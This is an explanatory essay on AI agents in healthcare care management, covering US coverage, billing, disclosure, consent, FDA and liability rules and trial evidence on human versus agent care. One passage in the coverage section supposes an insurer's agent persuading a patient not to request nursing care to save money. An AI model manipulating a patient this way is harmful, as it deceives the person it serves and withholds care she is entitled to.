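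The court hasn't decided who is right. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, as the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) shows. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

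### Where care management meets utilization management

These rules apply to utilization management, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a service. SB 1120 limits its AI provisions to the review of "requests for covered health care services". The rules don't cover a clinic's AI agent asking Mrs. Doyle how she slept, because no one is requesting or refusing a service.

Care management and coverage decisions can overlap when the agent belongs to the patient's insurer. Optum's spokesperson described nH Predict as a guide to the help a patient may need in the facility and after going home, which is ordinary care planning. A care manager who sees a predicted stay of 16 days and has a bathroom rail fitted on day 15 is doing care management, but an insurer that uses the same prediction to stop paying on day 16 is making a coverage decision, which requires a reassessment and a licensed reviewer.

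Medicare's definition of a coverage decision includes a plan's refusal to provide a service that the member believes it should provide, so a refusal during a phone call can count. Members can request these decisions themselves. If a member asks her plan's AI agent for two more weeks of nursing visits at home, the agent should record the request and send it to the people who review coverage rather than refuse it.

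An agent could also save the insurer money by persuading her not to ask for a nurse, for example by telling her that most people manage without one by now. SB 1120 would probably not apply, because no provider has made a request. The Medicare rule would be hard to enforce, because she would have no denial to appeal. Marcotte and Liao warn that care management programmes can deter patients from getting care. Their warning applies to calls like this, which the human-decision rules do little to prevent.

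### Whose time Medicare pays for

Medicare's payment rules affect care management much more directly. Its basic chronic care management code pays for at least 20 minutes of clinical staff time, directed by a physician or similar practitioner, in a calendar month. Other codes pay for longer work by staff or for the practitioner's own time. The American Medical Association's code book defines a clinical staff member as a person who works under supervision, so an AI agent's minutes can't count as clinical staff time.

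Suppose an agent makes four seven-minute calls to Mrs. Doyle in a month, and a nurse spends 12 minutes reading the summaries and acting on them. Mrs. Doyle has received 40 minutes of attention, but the practice can count only the nurse's 12 minutes, so it can't bill the code. If it billed the agent's minutes as a nurse's, it would risk prosecution or a lawsuit for false claims.

This time requirement protects human contact, but somewhat imperfectly. If an agent prepares the chart and cuts a nurse's time on a patient from 22 minutes to 15, the practice loses that month's payment for the patient. The nurse may spend the five more minutes needed for payment on something useful, or she may simply work more slowly.

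In 2025, Medicare added codes for advanced primary care management, which pay a monthly amount that depends on the patient's conditions and income. The practice must be able to provide a set of services, including round-the-clock access, a care plan and follow-up after hospital stays. The codes have no minimum time, so an agent can support these services without the practice losing billable minutes. But the codes still describe services provided by clinical staff under a practitioner's direction, so a practice that left everything to an agent would find it hard to justify billing for them.

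ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare experiment that began in July 2026, pays participating organisations on a recurring basis to manage conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. They earn the full amount only if enough patients reach measured targets. They need a physician as clinical director, but they don't have to log a nurse's minutes.

| Medicare payment | What it pays for | What an agent's call adds |
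|---|---|---|
| Transitional care management | Contact within two business days, a visit and 30 days of follow-up | Can prepare for the staff contact but not replace it |
| Chronic care management | At least 20 minutes of staff time a month | No billable minutes |
| Advanced primary care management | A monthly set of services, with no minimum time | Can support the services under a practitioner's direction |
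| ACCESS | Management of a condition, with full payment tied to results | Worth money if it helps patients reach the targets |

Outcome-based payment removes the penalty for using an agent and gives organisations a strong reason to use one. In a hypothetical case where an organisation receives $400 a year for a patient and a nurse costs $50 an hour, the whole payment would buy only 40 minutes of nursing a month. Any fixed payment creates the same pressure to limit nursing time.

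Payment for results also has to reward the right results. An organisation paid to lower Mrs. Doyle's blood sugar has less financial reason to ask why she sleeps in her armchair. Paying for staff time has its own faults, but it covers a conversation in which she might mention it.

### Telling patients that the caller is an AI

California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), in force since January 2025, requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to disclose their use of generative AI in some messages to patients about clinical information. These messages must carry a disclaimer that AI generated them and explain how to reach a person. On a phone call, the agent must give the disclaimer aloud at the start and the end.

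The duty doesn't apply if a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed the message. A nurse can review a drafted reply in the patient portal but not a live call, because she would have to approve each sentence before the agent spoke it. The exemption also assumes that review works, and the experiment by Biro and colleagues gives reason to doubt that.

Administrative messages, such as those about appointments, are also exempt, but an administrative call can turn clinical. If Mrs. Doyle mentions her breathing while the agent is booking a ride, the agent's answer may be clinical, and it will be too late to give the disclaimer at the start of the call. Giving the disclaimer on every call is simpler. The text doesn't list insurers among the organisations it covers, so a health plan's care management agent may fall outside it. Plans would do well to disclose anyway, since Mrs. Doyle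 has the same interest in knowing that she is talking to an AI, whichever organisation runs it.

Some states also restrict how companies may present an agent. Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has barred companies from using words or design features that imply an AI's advice comes from a licensed professional. Oregon also bars software from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse". Naming an agent "Nurse Sarah" would therefore be legally risky even if it introduced itself as an AI.

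Illinois is stricter about therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions. A licensed therapist can use AI for administrative work but must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. An agent could presumably remind Mrs. Doyle about a counselling appointment. It is less clear whether it could read her a depression questionnaire, and if she starts to cry, the agent shouldn't begin counselling her.

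Other states have different rules. According to TCS, an IT company, Texas requires disclosure of some AI use in diagnosis and treatment, and Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI law with one on automated decisions, which should take effect in 2027. A company that phones patients in several states will probably find it easiest to follow the strictest rule everywhere.

### Consent to be called

Federal law restricts calls by AI agents much as it restricts recorded calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires prior consent for most calls to mobile phones that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Patients can sue a clinic for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if it broke the law knowingly.

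Mrs. Doyle may already have given enough consent for a follow-up call. The FCC has treated a patient's giving her phone number to a health care provider as consent to related health care calls. Marketing calls need written consent. An invitation to join a programme that may charge her a monthly share of the cost doesn't fit clearly into either category, so the hospital should ask for her written permission before she leaves.

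The FCC exempts some health care calls to mobile phones, including follow-up after discharge, if they are free to the recipient and last no more than one minute. A minute is enough for a reminder but far too short to interview Mrs. Doyle about her symptoms. If a stranger now has her old number, neither the exemption nor her consent covers calls to it.

A patient can withdraw consent in any reasonable way, and the caller must comply within ten business days, though software can update its list during the call. The Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts needn't follow the FCC's reading of the act. A court could disagree with the agency about AI voices, but a clinic would be unwise to count on it.

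### When the software is a medical device

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for uses such as diagnosing or treating disease. Congress has exempted administrative software and some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support explains the second exemption.

To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

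- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she needn't rely mainly on the software.

The condition about professionals matters most for agents. A program that tells a nurse why Mrs. Doyle may be retaining fluid could qualify for this exemption, but it can't if it gives the same assessment directly to Mrs. Doyle.

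| What the software does | Likely treatment by the FDA |
|---|---|
| Books her cardiology visit | Administrative software, not a device |
| Summarises her chart for a nurse, with links to the sources | Probably exempt if the nurse can check the basis |
| Rates her weight gain as an emergency for the nurse on call | Harder to exempt, because she may have no time to check |
| Tells her that her weight gain can wait | Probably a device |
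| Calculates a new dose and tells her to take it | Probably a device |

These are general readings, and how they apply depends on the product's exact purpose. A vendor can't settle the question by writing "does not diagnose" in its brochure if it sells the agent to tell patients which symptoms need urgent care. The FDA chooses not to enforce some requirements for lower-risk software, so a device doesn't always need authorisation before sale. A clinic should ask the vendor which exemption or authorisation covers each function it plans to use.

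The exemption depends on whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, but it doesn't require evidence that they do so when busy or that they catch errors when they do.

The European Union's AI Act sets a more demanding standard for high-risk systems, including AI for emergency triage and many AI medical devices. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

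Those duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the act itself, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other laws already regulate, such as medical devices. An ordinary appointment agent would probably not be high-risk in either category.

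### Licences and professional standards

States license people to practise nursing and medicine, and an agent can't hold a licence. National guidelines from the state boards of nursing and the American Nurses Association allow a nurse to delegate suitable tasks to an assistant, but not clinical judgment. The guidelines concern human assistants, so they don't settle whether an agent's call to a patient counts as delegation. They do suggest a sensible division, in which the agent asks a patient about her breathing and a nurse decides what the answer means.

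Dose changes raise the same difficulty. State laws give licensed practitioners the power to prescribe, and these practitioners can sometimes authorise a nurse to adjust a dose under a written protocol. Most states haven't settled whether software may take the nurse's place. Utah needed a special regulatory agreement for its prescription-renewal pilot, and a clinic elsewhere shouldn't assume that a doctor's signature on a protocol is enough to let software adjust doses.

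Case management standards also assume that a qualified person does the work. The Case Management Society of America expects case managers to have a licence, certification or degree in a health or human services field. Its standards aren't law, but an employer or insurer can make them a condition of a job or contract, and a lawyer may use them to show what a careful case manager would have done.

Accreditors have mostly addressed how organisations govern AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers oversight, monitoring, staff training and the reporting of safety problems. URAC, which accredits case management programmes, launched an accreditation for health care AI the same year. Neither appears to specify how many of an agent's calls a nurse should review, so a clinic could meet the general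 expectations and still assign her too many.

### Who is liable when an agent fails to escalate?

Suppose the agent is told on Sunday that Mrs. Doyle slept in her armchair, it doesn't alert anyone, and she goes into hospital on Tuesday. She could sue the clinic, the vendor or both. No American court seems to have decided such a case about a care management agent, so liability would depend on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

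The clinic is the most obvious defendant because it chose the agent, set its scope and decided whether a nurse would be on duty. The vendor might be liable if a faulty update stopped the alerts, although courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product. A nurse who received the alert and ignored it could also be responsible, but it would be hard to blame her for the call if the alert never reached her.

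Yang and colleagues warn that responsibility becomes harder to assign when developers, clinics and clinicians all shape a system. They list unclear escalation rules as a separate gap in agent oversight. The two problems make each other worse. If the contract doesn't say who sets the three-pound limit, the vendor and the clinic can each blame the other for it.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Metaverse Law, a law firm. To hold the clinic liable, Mrs. Doyle would still have to show that someone failed in a duty to her and that the failure caused her harm. The clinic might argue that she would have needed hospital care even if a nurse had phoned on Sunday.

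The audit trail would be central evidence for both sides. The contract between the clinic and the vendor can determine whether the vendor reimburses the clinic for damages, but it normally can't take away Mrs. Doyle's right to sue the clinic.

Clinics should also be careful about what they promise patients. The claims against UnitedHealth survived because its documents told members who would make decisions. A clinic's leaflet is less clearly a contract than an insurance policy, but if it tells Mrs. Doyle that "a nurse reviews every call" and no nurse worked on Sunday, her lawyer will probably want to use it as evidence.

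## Should agents replace care managers or support them?

Agents should support rather than replace care managers where patients already have one. Trials suggest that human contact is part of why some care management programmes work, though it often isn't enough on its own. Nobody has shown that an agent can replace that contact. The case for an agent working largely alone is much stronger for patients who now get no care management.

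Few people in the industry publicly argue for replacement. In April, Hippocratic AI said its products would move healthcare "from scarcity to abundance" by giving every patient a personal health agent and every nurse an assistant. It said of its tool for hospital nurses, "The AI is the tool; the nurse is the clinician." But in the same announcement, the company promised patients "a single, continuous patient relationship" with its phone agent, which is close to a care manager's job.

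Health system executives mostly talk about freeing staff for other work. Intermountain's chief information officer told Becker's Hospital Review that agents let staff handle more complex and valuable interactions. BCG, a consultancy that advises insurers on AI, says agents can reshape insurers' work "not by cutting headcount" but by moving people to where they add the most value, though it says later in the same article that many manual processing roles will disappear.

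Nurses' organisations are more sceptical. The American Nurses Association treats AI as an addition to a nurse's knowledge and skill, not a substitute for them. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, accuses employers of using AI to automate and deskill nursing. In its 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses, 60 percent said they did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The union surveyed mainly its own members, so the figure may not represent all nurses.

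Almost everyone therefore claims to favour support, and the dispute is over whether employers will provide it. The argument for support has four premises:

1. Care management works partly through a trusted relationship.
2. Agents don't supply that relationship.
3. Agents can take over routine work.
4. The time this frees goes to patients who need a person.

### Does a trusted relationship keep patients out of hospital?

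The best-known test of intensive human care management found no benefit. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 patients in Camden, New Jersey, to usual care or to a programme of visits from a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers. The patients were often in hospital and had complicated medical and social problems.

Patients in the programme got far more attention than most care management provides. On average, staff made 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls to each patient and accompanied them to 2.5 medical appointments. Within 180 days, 62.3 percent of them were readmitted to hospital, compared with 61.7 percent of the control group. A small benefit is possible, but the trial's results rule out a reduction of more than about six percentage points.

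One explanation is that the team could only connect patients to services that existed. It aimed to visit each patient within five days of discharge and get them to a doctor or similar provider within seven, but met both goals for only 28 percent of patients. Some patients had no phone or stable housing. Providers also had few free appointments, and neither an agent nor a nurse can book one when none are available.

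The trial also shows how easily a programme can look effective. Every patient had been in hospital at least once in the six months before enrolment, so the share of patients with a recent hospital stay started at 100 percent and could only fall. It fell by 38 percentage points in the treatment group and by just as much in the control group. A company whose agent calls patients after a hospital stay could report the same drop even if the calls had no effect.

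The programme may have helped the patients who engaged most. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, used data collected before randomisation to predict who would engage with the team. They then compared treated and control patients with similar predictions, which keeps the comparison fair. Among the fifth of patients most likely to engage, 19.0 percent of treated patients returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 31.2 percent of control patients. By 180 days, the difference in readmission rates could have been due to chance.

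Three of the five researchers work for the Camden Coalition, which ran the programme, and the result comes from only 156 patients. It is also less encouraging for people with the hardest lives, because almost all of the patients most likely to engage had stable housing and none had recently been arrested. The coalition noted in its response to the original trial, *Healthcare hotspotting*, that its patients were younger and had more complex needs than those in most earlier studies.

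#### The Medicare trials

A larger set of trials gives more support to the relationship argument. Medicare paid 15 organisations to provide care management and randomly assigned eligible patients to receive it or not. *Six Features Of Medicare Coordinated Care Demonstration Programs That Cut Hospital Admissions* (Brown, Peikes and colleagues, 2012) covers the 11 programmes that continued after the first four years, with nearly 22,000 patients. All 11 programmes employed experienced nurses, who contacted patients about once or twice a month.

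Seven of the 11 programmes did not reduce hospital admissions, even among high-risk patients. The other four reduced them by 8 to 33 percent in that group, and by 10.7 percent when combined. Brown and colleagues then compared how nine of the programmes worked, because they did not have enough information about the other two.

| What the programme did | Four that cut admissions | Five that did not |
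|---|---|---|
| Nurses met patients in person about monthly or more | 3 | 1 |
| Nurses worked near physicians, joined appointments or saw physicians on hospital rounds | 4 | 1 |
| Nurses contacted patients during a hospital stay | 4 | 1 |
| Nurses usually heard promptly about a hospital visit | 3 | 3 |
| Nurses had medication information from a source besides the patient | 4 | 1 |
| Nurses taught patients with behaviour-change methods as well as facts | 3 | 1 |

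Successful and failed programmes were about equally likely to get prompt news of a hospital visit, but the successful ones were much more likely to contact the patient in the hospital. An agent could easily supply the news, but a nurse can act on it by meeting the patient and talking to the ward staff. The second row also suggests that a care manager needs the trust of physicians as well as patients. Mrs. Doyle's cardiologist may pay less attention to an accurate message from an agent than to a nurse he sees every week.

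But nine programmes are too few to identify the cause. If in-person contact made no difference, a split at least as favourable as the one in the table would still arise by chance about one time in six. The researchers also chose the high-risk group after the trials began, and the programmes weren't designed to test each feature separately.

One programme allows a more direct comparison because it changed its methods partway through. Washington University in St. Louis initially served most of its patients by phone from California, and total Medicare spending rose by 12 percent. It then moved the work to local care managers, who phoned patients often and sometimes met them in person. Peikes, Peterson and colleagues (2012) report in *How changes in Washington University's Medicare Coordinated Care Demonstration pilot ultimately achieved savings* that hospital admissions then fell by 12 percent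 and the programme saved more than it cost. They think the meetings helped staff build trust and notice problems missed by phone.

This is the closest the Medicare trials come to showing that a relationship matters. However, the university focused on the riskiest patients and improved its discharge planning and medication checks at the same time. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

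A care management programme that succeeds in one trial can fail in the next. The largest effect in the Medicare trials came from Health Quality Partners in Pennsylvania. *Testing the Replicability of a Successful Care Management Program* (Peterson et al., 2016) reports a second randomised trial of the programme, with 483 patients. According to FORRT's replication atlas, which tracks attempts to repeat published findings, the programme neither reduced hospital admissions nor saved Medicare money in that trial.

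#### Community health workers

The most encouraging results come from community health workers rather than nurses. IMPaCT, a programme developed in Philadelphia, hires these workers for traits such as empathy and trains them for a month. They often come from backgrounds similar to their patients'. Each worker asks patients what they think would improve their health, then helps them do it. One worker arranged free services at a local beauty shop for a depressed single mother who never put herself first, which no discharge protocol would have included.

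*Effects of a standardized community health worker intervention on hospitalization among disadvantaged patients* (Vasan, Morgan and colleagues, 2020) combined three randomised trials of the programme, with 1,340 patients in total. Although nobody had told the community health workers to keep patients out of hospital, their patients spent a total of 849 days there, compared with 1,258 for a control group of nearly the same size.

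In a later trial, the pandemic forced the workers to do almost everything by phone and text. Vasan, Knowles and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,230 patients in Portland, Oregon, to three months of the programme or to usual care (*Effects of a Standardized Community Health Worker Intervention on Health Care Utilization*). Six months after enrolment, monthly hospital days had fallen by 172 per 1,000 patients relative to the control group. The differences at nine and 12 months were smaller and could have been due to chance.

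About half of the six-month result may be due to a difference between the groups before enrolment. The treatment group started with about 79 more hospital days per 1,000 patients per month than the control group, and this gap might have closed on its own. The remaining difference of about 92 days would still be a large benefit, but it is less certain.

If the Portland result is real, a person can help patients without meeting them. This weakens the argument that agents can't do care management because they can't visit patients, but it doesn't show that an agent would do as well on the phone. Both IMPaCT studies compared human help with usual care. Some of the researchers also work for organisations that developed or run the programme.

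The evidence supports a modest version of the first premise. Human contact seems to help some patients, especially when staff also have reliable information and can arrange care. No trial has separated the effect of the relationship from that of the practical support that comes with it, and Camden shows that even plenty of both may not be enough to help patients.

### Can an agent supply the relationship?

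An agent can supply some parts of a relationship. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that identified six things patients value in human care: empathy, respect for the individual, a bond, respect for the patient's choices, good communication, and patience and commitment. An agent has an advantage in patience because it can listen to Mrs. Doyle for an hour without keeping anyone else waiting; it can also remember her neighbour's name.

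Commitment is harder to automate. If Mrs. Doyle stops answering, a care manager who knows her may worry, ring the neighbour and drive over. An agent can follow a rule to alert someone, but the commitment has to come from the person who gets the alert. It also takes a committed person to go with her to an appointment or persuade a busy clinic to see her.

Patients may form an attachment to an agent. Campos and colleagues describe a woman who had been messaging Jennifer at her clinic about refills and appointments. Jennifer was kind and chatted about personal matters. When the woman arrived for her visit and asked to say hello, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. Campos and colleagues ask whether discomfort at such a discovery comes from being misled or from having formed a relationship with something that isn't human.

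If patients object to being deceived, a clinic can solve the problem by telling them at the start that they are talking to an AI agent. Disclosure won't help patients who want to matter to another person, because it will only make clear that they don't. We can't tell from one story which concern is more common, and some patients may have neither as long as they get their refills.

Surveys show unease about AI, but the uses they cover differ somewhat from those in care management. Campos and colleagues report that before language models became common, about six in ten patients said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI in their care. People who object to AI in diagnosis might be happy for it to remind them about a blood test.

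#### Telling a machine what you wouldn't tell a nurse

Some people disclose more to a machine than to a person. In a 2014 experiment at the University of Southern California, people talked to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing personal information than those who believed a person did, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. University graduates surveyed by phone were also more willing to admit embarrassing facts, such as poor grades, to an automated questionnaire than to a human interviewer.

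This is an advantage for questions about alcohol, missed tablets or money. Mrs. Doyle, who doesn't want a nurse to pity her, might tell an agent that she can't afford her tablets. A clinic could reasonably let patients choose whether to answer such questions with an agent or a person.

Neither study involved sick people who spoke to the same caller for months, and patients might come to tell a nurse as much as they tell an agent as trust grows. No trials seem to compare what care management patients tell an agent with what they tell a nurse they know. Some patients may also say less to an agent because they know it records every word.

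Willingness to disclose also helps only with things patients knowingly hide. Mrs. Doyle isn't hiding that she sleeps in her armchair, so finding out depends on the caller asking. And if she admits that she can't pay for her tablets, someone still has to find her a cheaper prescription.

The second premise is therefore too strong. Agents can offer patience and memory, and some subjects are less embarrassing to discuss with them, but they can't take personal responsibility for a patient. Nobody has tested whether what they do offer improves health.

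### Routine work can be part of the relationship

Agents can already do some routine work well, such as booking visits, although checking their work takes up some of the time they save. Using them for this work could also make good programmes affordable. The four successful Medicare programmes reduced other spending on high-risk patients by about $123 per patient per month, but their fees were about $178. If an agent had cut the cost of those programmes by a third without making them less effective, they would have roughly paid for themselves. These are prices from 2002 to 2008, but a similar gap may still exist.

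It is hard to decide which tasks are routine. Hippocratic AI's tool for hospital nurses phones patients to teach them about their illness and medicines, which the company says could free one to four hours of nursing time per shift. But in the Medicare trials, strong patient education was one of the features that set the successful programmes apart. Three of the four successful programmes used it to help people change their habits, with methods such as motivational interviewing, in which the nurse draws out the patient's own reasons to change.

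Routine tasks may also give care managers a chance to talk with patients. When a nurse calls a patient to arrange a ride, they might spend one minute on the ride and five talking about the patient's grandson. That conversation may be why the patient later admits to having stopped a medication, even though it looks like wasted time on a timesheet. *The humanitarian AI paradox* (van der Boor and van der Boor, 2026) makes a similar point about mental health care in humanitarian crises, warning that an administrative efficiency gain can be a clinical loss if it leaves less time for listening and building trust.

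Agents should therefore start with work the patient never sees, such as searching charts, completing forms and waiting on hold with an insurer. Having agents call patients also saves time, but it removes some of the contact the relationship depends on.

### What employers do with the time they save

Employers can use the time an agent saves to allow longer conversations, increase caseloads or cut posts. In a hypothetical example, ten care managers each have 60 patients and 30 hours a week to spend on them, or 30 minutes per patient. Paperwork takes 15 of those minutes, and an agent cuts it to five.

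| Use of the saved time | Care managers | Patients | Weekly time with each patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 10 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Longer conversations for everyone | 10 | 600 | 25 minutes |
| More time for the 60 sickest | 10 | 600 | 115 minutes for them, 15 for the rest |
| Larger caseloads | 10 | 900 | 15 minutes |
| Fewer posts | About 7 | 600 | 15 minutes |

People who argue that agents should support care managers usually assume that employers will give the time saved to the sickest patients. The Medicare results suggest this would be a good use of it, because the benefits were concentrated in high-risk patients. But the agent saves the same 100 hours a week however they are used, and the clinic's managers decide how to use them.

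The few published examples point towards larger caseloads. In the Sentara pilot, care managers outside the hospital took on more patients, but the number of encounters rose much less than the number of patients. HonorHealth's chief transformation officer told Becker's Hospital Review that agents had helped staff "care for more patients with the same resources". At Intermountain, an agent that answers employees' questions does the work of about 40 full-time positions, but the article doesn't cover what happened to the people who used to do that work.

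Larger caseloads aren't necessarily bad. In the example, 300 more people get a care manager and nobody loses any time with theirs. But caseloads can easily grow too large. If managers gave each nurse 120 patients, she would have only ten minutes a week with each, less than she had before the agent was introduced.

BCG expects many health insurers to lose 30 to 50 percent of their experienced staff to retirement over the next decade. An insurer that promises no layoffs could still end up with far fewer care managers by not replacing those who leave. BCG recommends giving members with chronic conditions a dedicated human contact, and says that in its experience these members follow treatment better and cost less. BCG doesn't mention a control group, so the Camden result is a reason to be cautious about the savings.

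No published figures for 2025 or 2026 seem to compare care managers' posts and caseloads before and after their employers introduced agents. Without such figures, the fourth premise is mostly a promise. An employer that intends to keep that promise could set a maximum caseload before buying the agent, then publish how many minutes staff spend with high-risk patients each month.

### An agent or nothing

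Most eligible patients have no care manager to compare an agent with. A federal analysis of 2019 claims found that about 4 percent of the Medicare patients who appeared eligible for chronic care management received it. For the rest, an agent could be a large improvement even if it is worse than a nurse.

The cost difference makes this argument hard to dismiss. The Philadelphia programme cost about $1,499 per patient per year, so $1.5 million would pay for roughly 1,000 patients and, at the rate in the three trials, prevent about 650 hospital days. If an agent cost $50 per patient per year, enough for a weekly call at 46 cents and about half an hour of a nurse's time, the same money would cover 30,000 patients. The agent would then have to prevent only one hospital day for every 46 patients to match the programme.

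The nurse's half hour might be enough. Weekly calls to 30,000 people come to about 1.56 million calls a year. If the agent escalated 0.77 percent of them, as Hippocratic AI's did in August 2025, nurses would get about 12,000 cases. At ten minutes per case, that is 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job. Sicker patients would need more nurse time, but the budget allows for 15,000 hours.

However, an agent might not prevent even one hospital day per 46 patients. Brown and colleagues note that most of the unsuccessful Medicare programmes relied on phone calls alone to teach and monitor patients, much as agents do now. Those callers were people, and agents would probably not get much better results from the same calls. Agents may do better by calling more often or at the moment a patient's weight rises, but that needs testing.

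Harm also grows with scale. If one call in 100,000 included dangerous advice, 1.56 million calls a year would produce about 16 such cases, among people who would otherwise have had no call. Going without a call rarely means going without care, because these patients can usually ring their own doctor, and false reassurance from an agent might stop them from doing so.

A health system could settle much of this by running a randomised trial among patients it has no care manager for, so that nobody would lose a service they already had.

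The argument justifies giving an agent to people who have no care manager, but not taking a care manager away from people who do, a limit its supporters sometimes overlook. If Mrs. Doyle already has a nurse who knows her, the agent should be compared with that nurse rather than with having no care manager.

### A cheap service for poorer patients

An agent service introduced because it is better than nothing can become the only service on offer. Suppose an insurer starts by having agents call members who get no care management. After two years, it can report that every member has access to care management. When budgets tighten, nurses seem to duplicate the agents' work at a higher cost, so the insurer keeps them only in the plans that compete for well-off customers. Each decision seems reasonable by itself, but poorer members no longer have any chance of getting a nurse.

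This is a prediction, and there is no good evidence yet on whether it is happening in care management, but the pattern already appears elsewhere in AI. Campos and colleagues expect people who can pay for premium models to get more personal answers than those who use free ones. Van der Boor and van der Boor note that companies usually charge for language models by the amount of text processed, and that the same content takes more processing in many languages other than English. One comparison found that it took about 94 percent more in Portuguese and 151 percent more in Polish. A clinic with a fixed budget would get less from an agent for patients who speak those languages, and the agent may also make more mistakes with them.

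It would be perverse to give poorer patients only an agent when some of the strongest evidence for human care management comes from people like them. Nearly three-quarters of the patients in the Philadelphia trials, where human help had some of its best results, had household incomes below $15,000. The Camden patients were also poor, but their readmissions didn't fall, so income alone doesn't show who will benefit.

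Some patients in Camden also had no phone, so an agent that relies on calls couldn't help them. A team that can knock on doors could at least look for them.

The risk of a two-tier service doesn't justify withholding agents from people who have no other help. It would be unfair to refuse them a call today because an insurer might misuse the programme later. But because of that risk, human care should be measured separately. Insurers and clinics should report how many hours care managers spend with patients in each income group, excluding calls from agents.
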